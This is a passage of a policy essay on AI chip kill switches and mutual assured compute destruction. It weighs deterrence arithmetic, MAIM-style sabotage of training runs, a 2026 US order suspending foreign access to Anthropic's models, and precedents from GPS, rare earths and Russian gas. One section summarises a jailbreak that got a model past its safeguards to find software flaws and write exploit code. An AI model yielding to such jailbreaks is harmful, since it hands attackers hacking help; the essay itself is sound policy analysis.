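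With the figures above, this would be a reasonable choice. If the other governments put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent, a shutdown that eliminated the risk would save them 100 and cost them 200. But that estimate could be wrong, and Kokotajlo says his biggest worry about the whole plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous.

Kokotajlo still thinks this would be much better than the current course. The world would have had several more years to prepare, and the risk would be low enough that other countries had decided not to destroy the chips. But their decision would show only that they expected to lose less from the risk than from a shutdown. If a shutdown cost them 400, they could rationally accept a 39 per cent chance of disaster.

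Kokotajlo also argues that other countries would destroy the chips if they thought the United States was about to use superintelligence to conquer the world. MACD is probably most believable in this case, since a country that expects to lose everything has little reason to protect its data centres. It is less believable against an American president who seizes power at home and promises to leave everyone else alone. Chinese and European citizens would bear the economic damage of that shutdown, and most of the benefit would go to Americans.

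Davidson would limit the damage by building less hardware. He would start by banning new compute and new chip factories while software improved slowly. Governments could add hardware later if they needed it, but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres they already had. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative" but prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Plenty of compute would also let companies adopt safer kinds of AI that might need ten times as much. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter who favours heavy restrictions on the supply of compute guesses that these alone could gain 15 to 30 years. A smaller build-up would also make the threat to use the switch more believable, because the holder would lose less by carrying it out.

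### No launch to detect and no smaller penalty

The LessWrong critique *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that the plan covers monitoring and destroying compute at length but includes almost nothing on settling disagreements before a country resorts to destruction. International agreements usually limit what the parties can fight over. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a system for settling disputes that is supposed to produce different results from a pure contest of strength. In the continual-learning example, strength alone would decide the dispute, and the critic asks if the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The critic doubts that the omission was an oversight. Any procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want to give another country the deciding vote.

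One author replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better system if somebody proposed one. Even without it, the author argued, research transparency and MACD would be a significant improvement on the present, when governments improvise case by case. The critic answered that the lack of structure could stop governments from signing at all, because a rival with the power to cripple their economy is a definite risk, while AI takeover is a vague and uncertain one.

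A rough deal may well be better than none, as the paper argues. But if the deal's only penalty is too large for most breaches, a country can commit those breaches without facing it, which leaves a gap in deterrence. Tariffs fill some of that gap, though governments can already impose them without a deal.

MACD also lacks a clear warning signal. Radar clearly shows a missile launch, as the critic notes, and no government could claim to have missed it. If the warning were a pattern in some research logs, a government that wanted to avoid a shutdown could always find an expert to say that nothing was wrong.

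The critic concludes that, without a clear signal, leaders should think a real AI danger is less likely to trigger MACD and something unrelated is more likely to. The critic's example of an unrelated motive is a China that gains because its economy depends less on AI chips. This is compatible with Davidson's figures, in which China comes off worse, because Davidson compares the compute each country has left, while the critic compares the damage to their economies. China could fall further behind in AI and still suffer less economic damage. Whether its leaders were tempted to trigger MACD would depend on which of these they cared about more.

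War could also trigger a shutdown. Kokotajlo mentions that the deal could break down over Taiwan, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. In a war, each side would have military reasons to switch off the other's compute, whatever the other was using it for.

Siting carries the greatest danger that a country will seize its exposed data centres during a false alarm. Friedman contrasts these "economic hostages" with nuclear forces that can survive a first strike. A country with missile submarines can wait during a doubtful alarm because it could still retaliate after an attack. Continue messages share some of this advantage, because a government whose own chips have just stopped can still withhold its messages an hour or a day later. It therefore has less reason to act on a doubtful alarm.

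### Sabotage without consent

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls MACD a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an idea that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in 2025. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from secretly corrupting a training run to firing missiles at the data centres. The three argue that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage and that the major AI powers are already in this situation.

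The main difference is that MACD needs the target's consent. The target has to install the switch, put its data centres within its rival's reach and let inspectors in. MAIM needs none of that, so a state can threaten a rival that would never sign a treaty. But the state's hackers have to find their own way past the target's defences. The threat is also harder to prove, because showing the target how the hackers would break in tells it what to repair.

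Sabotage can also be small. Ruining one training run harms the saboteur much less than losing all its new compute would, and if the target can't tell who did it, there may be no retaliation. MAIM therefore offers responses to a moderate breach that MACD lacks. But its most destructive options are more dangerous than MACD's. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese missiles hitting data centres in Northern Virginia could easily lead to a world war. The point of building data centres in places like Mongolia is to avoid that.

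Retaliation can discourage enforcement here too. If China depends on AI as much as America does, it has to consider what American hackers would do to its data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a published response by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

### When only one side holds a switch

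If the host can't switch off the holder's compute, Davidson's problem becomes much smaller. The holder's data centres keep running after a shutdown, and its lead over the host grows. Suppose the immediate cost falls from 200 to 20 and the harm from a disaster is still 1,000. If saving the switch had no value for the other reasons, a shutdown would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than 2 percentage points. If the holder could expect to keep a switch worth 40 by waiting, the reduction would have to exceed 6 points. The single-use objection matters more in this one-sided case because the immediate cost no longer outweighs every other consideration.

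The holder would still suffer some damage. Its companies may own the data centres that stop working, or rent computing from them, and the host can retaliate, for example by cutting off mineral exports. But the holder can prepare for much of this. It could move important work to data centres at home before it made any threat.

MacAskill's project is less clearly one-sided. The United States would host half of the project's compute, but it would also be a holder, because the leaders of every founding member, including the American president, would have access to the kill switches. If the allies shut down the American half, Washington might shut down the other half. The allies would then face a choice much like China's under MACD, unless they could first lock the United States out of the system.

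Kokotajlo wanted the prospect of heavy losses to restrain the holder. A truly one-sided switch would remove that restraint. The holder may then be tempted to use it over a tariff, and the host knows this when it decides whether to accept the switch. China could demand a switch over American compute in return, but Malaysia lacks that bargaining power and would have to rely on Washington's promise never to use the switch to win a trade dispute.

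## What happened when access to American computing was cut off?

Washington had made no such promise to its allies when it cut them off from two of the most capable AI models on the market in June 2026. It did so with a legal order to a company, the simplest kind of switch. Nobody disabled any chips, and Washington was not trying to stop a power grab. But foreign customers did lose access to American AI overnight and then regained it, so their governments' responses are some of the little evidence on how a host behaves after a first cut-off.

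### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against its use in hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter, which required a licence for any export or transfer of the models, with financial and civil penalties for violations.

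Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models kept working. The shutdown came three days after release.

The reason was a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic says the other company was Amazon and the model was Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

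Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could spot the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an interest in this dispute, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so there is little to compare with the company's account. A switch meant as a deterrent could not work this way, because nobody could tell what they had to avoid doing.

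The official had told Axios at the start that the lockdown might last only a few weeks, and it did. On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reports that the department's letter didn't mention Fable 5. On the evening of 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after Anthropic pulled them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

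By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government more early access to its most powerful models, staff to help with testing, and a share of its compute.

The order seems to have worked as pressure on a company, and it left Washington able to do the same again. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by 1 July the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best product for nearly three weeks, so it had good reason to take the request seriously. An American AI company can't easily move out of reach of American law, so the single-use objection has little force in this case.

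The objection is about foreign customers, who can leave. The June cutoff was a weak test of whether they would, because they had been using Fable 5 for only three days. Hardly any of them could have come to depend on it, and they could go back to the model they had used the week before. A health service that had run on Fable 5 for two years would have been in much more trouble.

### What Europe had already planned

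The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a package of laws and strategies for relying less on foreign technology. It presented the package on 3 June, after several delays, according to Jahangir (2026), in *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness*. That was nine days before the June order, so the package was not a response to it. At the presentation, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

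The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act matters most here. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing for legislators, traces the idea to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. The opening memorandum of the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) says that three non-European companies control more than 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. The memorandum also warns that unilateral decisions abroad could disrupt services in Europe, much as happened nine days later.

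The act would sort cloud services into four assurance levels. Public bodies would have to assess how sensitive each job is and buy a service at the matching level. The table takes the criteria from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) and the Commission's working assumptions about demand from a law firm's guide on Mondaq, a legal information site.

| Level | Main conditions | Expected share of public-sector work |
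|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider, equipment and data are in the EU | About 70% |
| 2 | Staff are in the EU too, and a foreign-controlled provider must prevent foreign states from disrupting the service | About 20% |
| 3 | No foreign control, unless the Commission has recognised the provider's home country; staff are EU citizens | Most of the rest |
| 4 | No foreign control at all, including over the software | About 1% |

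A provider at level 1 can be American-owned, so most public-sector work would remain exposed to an order like the one in June. Level 2 is the first to deal with cut-offs. At that level, a foreign-controlled provider has to show that its home government can't interrupt the service or make the provider enforce sanctions that European law doesn't accept. The provider also needs a plan for moving to other software if a foreign government imposes restrictions.

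An American company probably could not fully meet that condition. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, points out that a sanctions order overrides any contract that says otherwise. Companies can only make a cut-off slower and harder to hide. Microsoft, for instance, has committed to keeping a copy of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if it had to stop serving them. That might shorten an outage considerably, though the copy would go out of date without Microsoft's updates.

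Even level 4 has a large hole in it, because the criteria exclude hardware. A European company with European staff and software could qualify while running entirely on American chips. If those chips needed continue messages from Washington, a level 4 service would stop as quickly as any other. (A switch in the chip's firmware might fall under the rules, since firmware is software.)

Other critics doubt that the act would do much even for software. Irion (2026), writing with Zuzanna Warso in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, concludes that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help a European alternative grow. The act was still a proposal on 18 November 2026, and adoption before 2027 is unlikely, according to the guide on Mondaq. The Commission hopes to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, far longer than the 19 days the June outage lasted.

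The order did give the package much more publicity. According to the same guide, the Commission treated the episode as vindication, and there were renewed calls for technological sovereignty across European capitals. But the EU was already drafting laws to escape Washington's reach before anyone used the switch, and it would have continued without the order. The chance that an unused switch would still work later, which is r in the rule for when a holder should act, was therefore already below 1.

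### What the allies asked for

The order's direct effects are easier to see in diplomacy. Three days after the order, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, began a summit in Evian, France, where they discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models despite the ban, according to three diplomats quoted in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The partners could be countries or companies, and would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China, The National (2026) reports.

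Emmanuel Macron, the French president, led talks on the idea with other leaders and technology executives. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI were in Evian. Newsday (2026) reports that Macron urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself, and warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access off like a light. A government that holds a kill switch should count that loss when deciding whether to use it, because customers pay less for a service that may be cut off suddenly, even if the government never stops it again.

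Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said that every country should be able to benefit from the technology and that Europe also had to catch up. In the reactions that followed, European leaders likewise wanted access to American AI restored that week and wanted to depend less on it in the long run.

In late June, with Fable 5 still offline, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build an AI supply chain among Western allies. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, describes the bargaining. France dropped its objections after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls, for example on ASML's machines. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, travelled to Washington to sign. His first request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but he did not receive even an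 informal one.

The United Arab Emirates has had more success. Washington has promised it continued access to American chips as long as it keeps to agreed security terms, and officials have called the promise "ironclad". Chavez notes that the promise is not a law. Under existing rules, the US government can revoke an export licence without notice.

### Was it really a kill switch?

Reiners, writing in October, thinks European fears were overblown. He sees the order as a kneejerk response to the alleged jailbreak, using the only tool the administration had. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, he argues, it had less self-destructive ways to do it than making its most profitable companies stop selling. He seems right about the motive, since a government planning to put pressure on Europe would presumably not have started by taking the product away from Americans as well.

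Chavez, writing in July, doesn't think the order was aimed at anyone either, and calls it a general withdrawal from foreign markets. He worries that each visible cut-off gives partners another reason to replace American technology, and he expects some of them to turn to Chinese suppliers. He therefore wants binding rules on when Washington may cut off an ally.

The two mostly agree, and Reiners also wants Washington to guarantee access. But a host can want a way out without believing in a plot. Customers who lost a service because a regulator panicked have learned that this can happen, and may find it more worrying than a deliberate threat because they could have done nothing to avoid it.

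Reiners thinks Europe may be tempted by Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Once a ministry has a copy, no foreign government can withdraw it. He says these models perform comparably to American ones and are much cheaper to run. That slightly overstates their performance, since in early December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best of them about three months behind the best closed models. They also need chips, so they protect a host against an order to a model company but not against a kill switch in its hardware.

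So far the temptation hasn't led to much. The holder of a kill switch can lose the host's trust, the host's dependence and the secrecy of the switch by using it. In June Washington lost mainly trust. The allies' first request was for a guarantee, which they wouldn't have made if they were confident of their supply. Their dependence barely changed, and Chavez observes that they asked for access rather than a way to leave. There was little secrecy to lose because export control law is public, although everyone now knows that a ban on foreigners can take a model away from Americans too.

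If AI companies now build reliable nationality checks, the next order could exempt American users. It would then do the United States less harm, and fewer Americans would complain on behalf of foreign customers. Reiners says that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 summit, although Washington lifted the June order two weeks later. Washington can still send the same letter again at any time, so in this case the switch was not single-use.

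A shutdown aimed at a power grab would probably not go as smoothly. The allies were friendly governments that lost only two models and expected to get them back soon. Plotters would lose most of their compute, and they would know that the switch's holder meant to keep it off until they gave up, after which they might face prison. They would therefore have far more reason to seize hardware or strip out the switch. The June case also doesn't show how a government would treat the switch after a shutdown had saved it from a coup.

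### The prosecutor's email

Another American cut-off targeted Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people accused of war crimes and other grave offences. In 2025 the United States sanctioned him over the court's arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister. The sanctions made it illegal for American companies to do business with Khan, who then reportedly lost the email account that Microsoft hosted for the court.

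Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect Khan. According to Chavez, Microsoft later corrected that testimony, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose its service. If those reports are right, the court may have disconnected Khan itself, but because Microsoft had left it no real choice.

This was a more sophisticated use of the power than the June order. Washington sanctioned one person, and the whole court complied because it risked losing everyone's email. A legal switch can cut off a single account, so its holder isn't limited to a penalty too large for most offences. The case also shows that a switch can work through an unwilling company, since Microsoft had no quarrel with the court but couldn't ignore the sanctions.

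The court's response fits the single-use objection. In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the ICC would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany. Once the court has moved, Washington can't threaten it through that software again. But replacing a fleet of AI chips is much harder, because the court is one institution with ordinary office needs, and other companies and open-source projects offer usable email and word processing.

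### China's suspicions about the H20

In China, the suspicion that chips could be controlled from abroad prompted official action, although no one had cut off access through them. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, to comply with American limits on exports to China. Washington stopped its sale in April 2025 and agreed in July to let it resume. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to get into or control a chip. It cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

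In August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a denial titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He said Nvidia's chips have no kill switches and argued that they never should, because hackers would find and exploit any built-in weakness. He compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

Nvidia's denial was weak evidence, because a company that had built a secret switch would say the same thing. Nobody published evidence of a backdoor in the H20, but proving that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains no hidden function is extremely difficult. American politicians were also asking for something close to what the regulator feared, and Nvidia's later move towards location checks won't have reassured Beijing.

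Chinese companies were eager to order the H20 when sales resumed. In August, according to press reports, Chinese officials discouraged them from using it, especially for government work, and Nvidia told some of its suppliers to stop production. Nvidia reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 and about $50 million in the quarter ending in October. Its finance chief said large orders had not come because of geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

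Suspicion explains only part of that collapse. Chinese buyers had already learned from the American ban in the spring that Washington could stop the supply, and the Chinese government wanted them to buy from domestic makers such as Huawei. The security scare may have been partly an excuse. According to Reiners, the Trump administration relaxed controls on Nvidia's exports to China in 2025 because restricting the supply would only have given Huawei more of the market.

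Still, the contrast with Europe is bad news for a country that plans to keep its kill switch by never using it. European governments asked for more American AI after a real cut-off, while Beijing turned its companies away from a chip over a switch that nobody had shown to exist. China had worse but usable chips from Huawei and a government willing to make companies accept them, whereas Europe had no equivalent supplier.

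## Have cut-offs in other fields worked only once?

China was wary of relying on American technology long before the H20. In the 1990s its armed forces depended on the Global Positioning System (GPS), which Washington could turn against them, and China spent the next quarter of a century building a replacement. Unlike the 2026 model cut-off, the GPS case is old enough to show whether the supplier could still use its leverage years later. China's own restrictions on rare earths and Russia's on gas can also be followed over several years.

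| Buyer and product | What the supplier cut, or the buyer feared losing | Dependence before | Dependence later | Time to find a substitute | Could the supplier use the lever again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, GPS | Signals for its missiles and ships; no proven cut-off | Heavy, with Russia's system the only other one | None since 2020 | 6 years for limited service at home, 26 for the whole world | No |
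| Europe, GPS | All signals; no cut-off | Heavy | Own system, used alongside GPS | About two decades | Barely |
| India, GPS | Data during the 1999 Kargil war; unproven | Heavy | Armed forces still use GPS | Unfinished | Yes |
| Japan, rare earths | Shipments for about two months in 2010 | About 90% of imports from China | About 60% a decade later | Over a decade for refining | Yes, twice in 2025 |
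| EU, Russian gas | Pipeline gas, in stages, 2021–22 | About 45% of gas imports | About 15% in 2023 | About two years | Hardly |

### Satellite navigation

GPS satellites broadcast signals that anyone can receive for free. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the public signal, a practice called Selective Availability, so that civilian receivers were accurate only to about 100 metres. Military receivers could remove the error. This gave Washington leverage over every foreign user at once, but the leverage was weak because ground stations could broadcast corrections that cancelled the error, as the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) explains.

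The blurring also caused problems for American troops. During the 1991 Gulf War the Pentagon turned it off because many soldiers carried commercial receivers that they had bought or their families had sent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War*. Hein, an engineer who worked on Europe's rival system, writes in the history *Inside Galileo* that Washington instead degraded the signal in that war. The magazine is probably right, since it gives a specific reason and the National Research Council also mentions easing the blurring when troops were short of military receivers.

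In May 2000, President Clinton ended Selective Availability, the deliberate blurring of civilian GPS signals worldwide. His statement, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2000), added that the United States had shown it could deny GPS signals to a single region when its security was at stake. Washington therefore gave up a worldwide control once it had one it could limit to a region. On 18 September 2007, it decided to buy the next generation of satellites without the blurring feature, which made the change permanent, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Selective Availability Feature Eliminated from GPS III Satellites*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that an official advisory board had come to believe that merely keeping the feature made other countries distrustful while rivals to GPS were emerging.

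Chavez cites this as a precedent for Washington limiting its own power to disable a technology, though it was a much narrower step than a promise about cloud or AI services would be. It also didn't stop Europe or China from building substitutes. Europe approved its own system two years after the blurring ended, and China carried on with BeiDou, which it had begun in the 1990s.

#### Did a lost missile lead to BeiDou?

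The usual story about BeiDou, China's equivalent of GPS, begins in March 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan. Chan's article *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent* quotes a retired senior military official who said that the first missile hit its target but the army lost track of the second and third. The official blamed the loss on Washington denying access to GPS and said the episode prompted China to build its own system.

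There are good reasons to doubt this account. The official is unnamed and spoke more than a decade later. The article also ties the crisis to a proposal for "state-to-state" relations that Taiwan's president didn't make until 1999. China Brief's *BeiDou And Strategic Advancements in PRC Space Navigation* (2024) mentions one lost missile, not two. Nobody has published evidence that the United States interfered. Ordinary blurring would have put a missile about 100 metres off target, which doesn't amount to losing it.

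China had also started work on BeiDou before 1996. *China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2022) puts the start of development in 1994. *China's Alternative to GPS and its Implications for the United States* (Wilson, 2017), a report for a US congressional commission, repeats the missile story but also notes that China's army had seen its dependence as a weakness since at least the mid-1980s. China Brief gives two earlier causes. American forces used GPS to great effect in the Gulf War, and in 1993 the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was stuck in the Indian Ocean for 24 days after Washington accused it of carrying chemical weapons materials to Iran. China alleged that the Americans had jammed the ship's GPS. At most, then, the events of 1996 made China more determined to finish BeiDou.

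BeiDou covered China by the end of 2000, the Asia-Pacific region in 2012 and the whole world in 2020. Wilson reports spending of $2.57 billion up to 2012 and plans for another $6.41–8.02 billion by 2020. That is $9–10.6 billion in total, for a service that China could already get free. Chinese phones can still use GPS, because most receivers combine several systems. But the United States has lost the leverage it had from being able to cut off GPS, although it has never been shown to have done so.

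The United States has also lost some of its leverage over other countries. According to China Brief, Pakistan became the first country to receive BeiDou's full military service in 2018, and Iran followed in 2021. A 2017 agreement between Washington and Beijing made the civilian signals of GPS and BeiDou compatible, so countries can now switch with little new equipment, and the first country to move away from GPS bore most of the cost.

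#### Europe hedged against an ally

Europe had less reason to fear that America would shut off its access to GPS. A 2004 report from CSIS, a Washington think tank, put the likelihood at nil. It said Americans could not believe the official explanation for Galileo, Europe's own satellite navigation system, and suspected a commercial motive or an attempt to gain some control over US military activity. Hein agrees that officials exaggerated many of Galileo's benefits, but considers ending the GPS monopoly and keeping up in high technology sound motives.

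Europe had first asked to share control of GPS. In March 1998 its governments told the European Commission to explore a joint system, but for military reasons the Americans refused to consider joint ownership or a real European role in running GPS. The Commission proposed Galileo the following February, at an estimated cost of €2.2–2.95 billion, according to EUR-Lex's *Satellite navigation*. This is encouraging for a kill switch with several holders, since a host with a say in the system may have less reason to replace it.

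Even a very small chance of a shut-off can justify hedging if enough depends on the service. ESA's *Why Europe needs Galileo* cites a Commission estimate that 6–7 per cent of Europe's economic output, worth around €800 billion, relied on satellite navigation. Spending €3 billion would be worthwhile to avoid a 0.4 per cent chance of losing that much. A real shut-off would have cost less than €800 billion, though, and Galileo cost far more than €3 billion.

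#### India had a motive and still didn't finish

In the Indian account, the United States refused India GPS data during the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan, and India built its own satellite navigation system as a result. ThePrint's *India's NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026) presents this as fact. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* traces it to Indian newspaper articles published 15 or more years after the war, and uses the word "reportedly". Lele (2016), an Indian defence analyst and retired air force officer, knew of no official public record of a refusal and dated the start of development to around 2010. The United States may still have refused, since governments don't always publish such decisions, but a gap of about eleven years makes the refusal a doubtful explanation for India's decision to build its own system.

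India still depends on other countries. By July 2026 its own system had only three working satellites, one fewer than it needs to fix a position, and its armed forces were relying on American and Russian signals. Even the substitute depended on foreign parts, because the atomic clocks on its early satellites, which had been a recurring problem, came from Switzerland. The Free Press Journal's *ISRO Scripts Space Success! NVS-03 Becomes Operational, NavIC Gets 4 Active Satellites* (2026) reports that a fourth satellite entered service in early December, out of the seven the design calls for.

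### Rare earths in 2010 and 2025

Axelrod and Iliev thought China had wasted its rare-earth leverage in 2010, when it stopped shipments to Japan over a detained fishing captain. In 2025 China used that leverage again, with much greater effect.

It is unclear whether China embargoed rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010. China denied doing so, and it had already cut its export quota for the whole world by about 40 per cent that summer, before the captain's arrest. Amy King and Shiro Armstrong examined Japanese import figures in 2013 and found no clear sign of a ban aimed at Japan. Traders did report blocked shipments, however, and Japan treated the threat as real. It financed Lynas, an Australian mining company, and reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent over the next decade.

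Some rare-earth prices rose tenfold or more by mid-2011, which drew in new mines, led manufacturers to use less, and seemed at first to have broken China's hold on supply. Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes, who studied the episode, stress how quickly companies adjusted. But prices then collapsed, and Molycorp, which had reopened a large mine in California, went bankrupt in 2015. China scrapped its export quotas the same year after losing a World Trade Organization case, so buyers could again get cheap Chinese supplies and had little reason to pay for alternatives. A later owner restarted the mine and for years sent its output to China for refining.

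Mining was easier to move out of China than refining. China still has roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare-earth refining capacity, according to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*, and it makes a similar share of the strongest magnets. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. By May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for a week. The United States agreed to a truce and eased some of its own export restrictions. In October China announced much wider controls. Within weeks the two presidents had met, China had suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States had lowered a tariff and suspended a rule extending its export controls to thousands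 more companies.

China therefore used this leverage twice in seven months and gained something both times. This is strong evidence against a general rule that a cut-off works only once. If substitutes take a decade to build, even an angry buyer may have to return to the same supplier.

But the buyers' response in 2025 may be harder to undo than their response after 2010. In July the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which now owns the Californian mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years, which protects it from the kind of price collapse that ruined Molycorp. China may have years of leverage left, but it can no longer count on cheap exports to drive its competitors out of business.

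### Russian gas from 2021

Russia also kept its leverage over Europe's gas supply after first using it. In January 2009, during a price dispute with Ukraine, Russia stopped deliveries across that country for about two weeks, and parts of south-eastern Europe ran short of heating. Most European governments saw this as a quarrel between Moscow and Kyiv. Germany opened Nord Stream, a new pipeline from Russia under the Baltic Sea, in 2011, and the EU went on to buy more Russian gas than before. Lithuania, by contrast, opened a floating terminal for liquefied gas in 2014 to reduce its dependence on Russia.

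The second use came in stages. In 2021 Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, met its long-term contracts but stopped selling extra gas and left its European storage sites unusually empty before the winter. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Gazprom cut off Poland, Bulgaria, Finland and several large buyers elsewhere after they refused to pay in roubles. It reduced Nord Stream to 40 per cent of capacity in June, to 20 per cent in July and to nothing by early September. Explosions wrecked the pipelines later that month, so Russia could not have quickly restored most of that supply.

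Russia's share of the EU's gas imports, including liquefied gas, fell from about 45 per cent in 2021 to about 15 per cent in 2023. Norway and the United States sold Europe more gas, and Germany completed its first floating gas terminal in under ten months. Households and factories used about 18 per cent less gas than normal over the first winter. Russia's staging of the cuts also helped Europe, because each cut gave governments a reason to fill their storage sites before the next.

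The cut-off was extremely expensive. Gas prices in August 2022 were more than ten times their level in early 2021. European governments set aside over €500 billion to protect consumers and businesses, according to the think tank Bruegel, though much of that moved the cost from households to taxpayers. Gazprom profited from the high prices at first, but it reported a loss of about $7 billion for 2023, its first annual loss in more than two decades. It couldn't simply sell the gas to China, because the pipelines from its main western Siberian fields run to Europe.

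Russia's gas cut-off failed in its most obvious purpose, since Europe's governments kept arming Ukraine. It also largely ended Russia's ability to try again. Hungary and Slovakia still buy Russian gas by pipeline, but in January 2026 the EU adopted a law to end all imports by late 2027. The replacement supplies have risks too. According to Just Security, the war with Iran has disrupted the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's daily oil and gas supply flows.

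Of these cases, Russian gas comes closest to fitting the single-use claim. But cutting off gas worked a little in 2009, and Russia lost its leverage only when it used nearly all of it against buyers who could find other sellers.

### How often do threats work?

These cases are well known because they were dramatic, so they can't show how often economic threats succeed. Researchers have tried to find out by compiling hundreds of cases of sanctions, which are restrictions on trade or finance that governments use to change another government's behaviour.

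The best-known collection, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, covers 204 episodes from the First World War to 2000 and counts 34 per cent as at least partial successes. Robert Pape examined an earlier edition, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five. He argued that in most of the others the target had not really given in, or had done so for another reason, such as military force.

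Collections like this mostly leave out threats that worked without being carried out. Chavez describes one from February 2026, when the US Treasury proposed cutting a Swiss bank, MBaer, off from the American financial system. The next day the bank, which was already fighting a Swiss order revoking its licence, dropped its appeal and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure, so it would not appear in a list of imposed sanctions.

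Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that if both sides think ahead, a target that is going to give in should do so when threatened, to avoid the damage, so the targets that suffer sanctions are the stubborn ones. Suppose a government makes 100 threats and 40 targets back down at once. It imposes sanctions on the other 60, and 12 of them give in later. Anyone who counts only imposed sanctions finds 12 successes in 60, or 20 per cent, although threats and sanctions together worked in 52 cases out of 100.

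Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi addressed the gap with a dataset of 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005 that includes threats as well as imposed sanctions. In these cases, targets gave in more often to threats than to sanctions already in force, as Drezner expected. The size of the difference depends on whether a negotiated compromise counts as a success. The newer Global Sanctions Data Base covers more recent cases but records only imposed sanctions, so researchers can't use it to compare them with threats.

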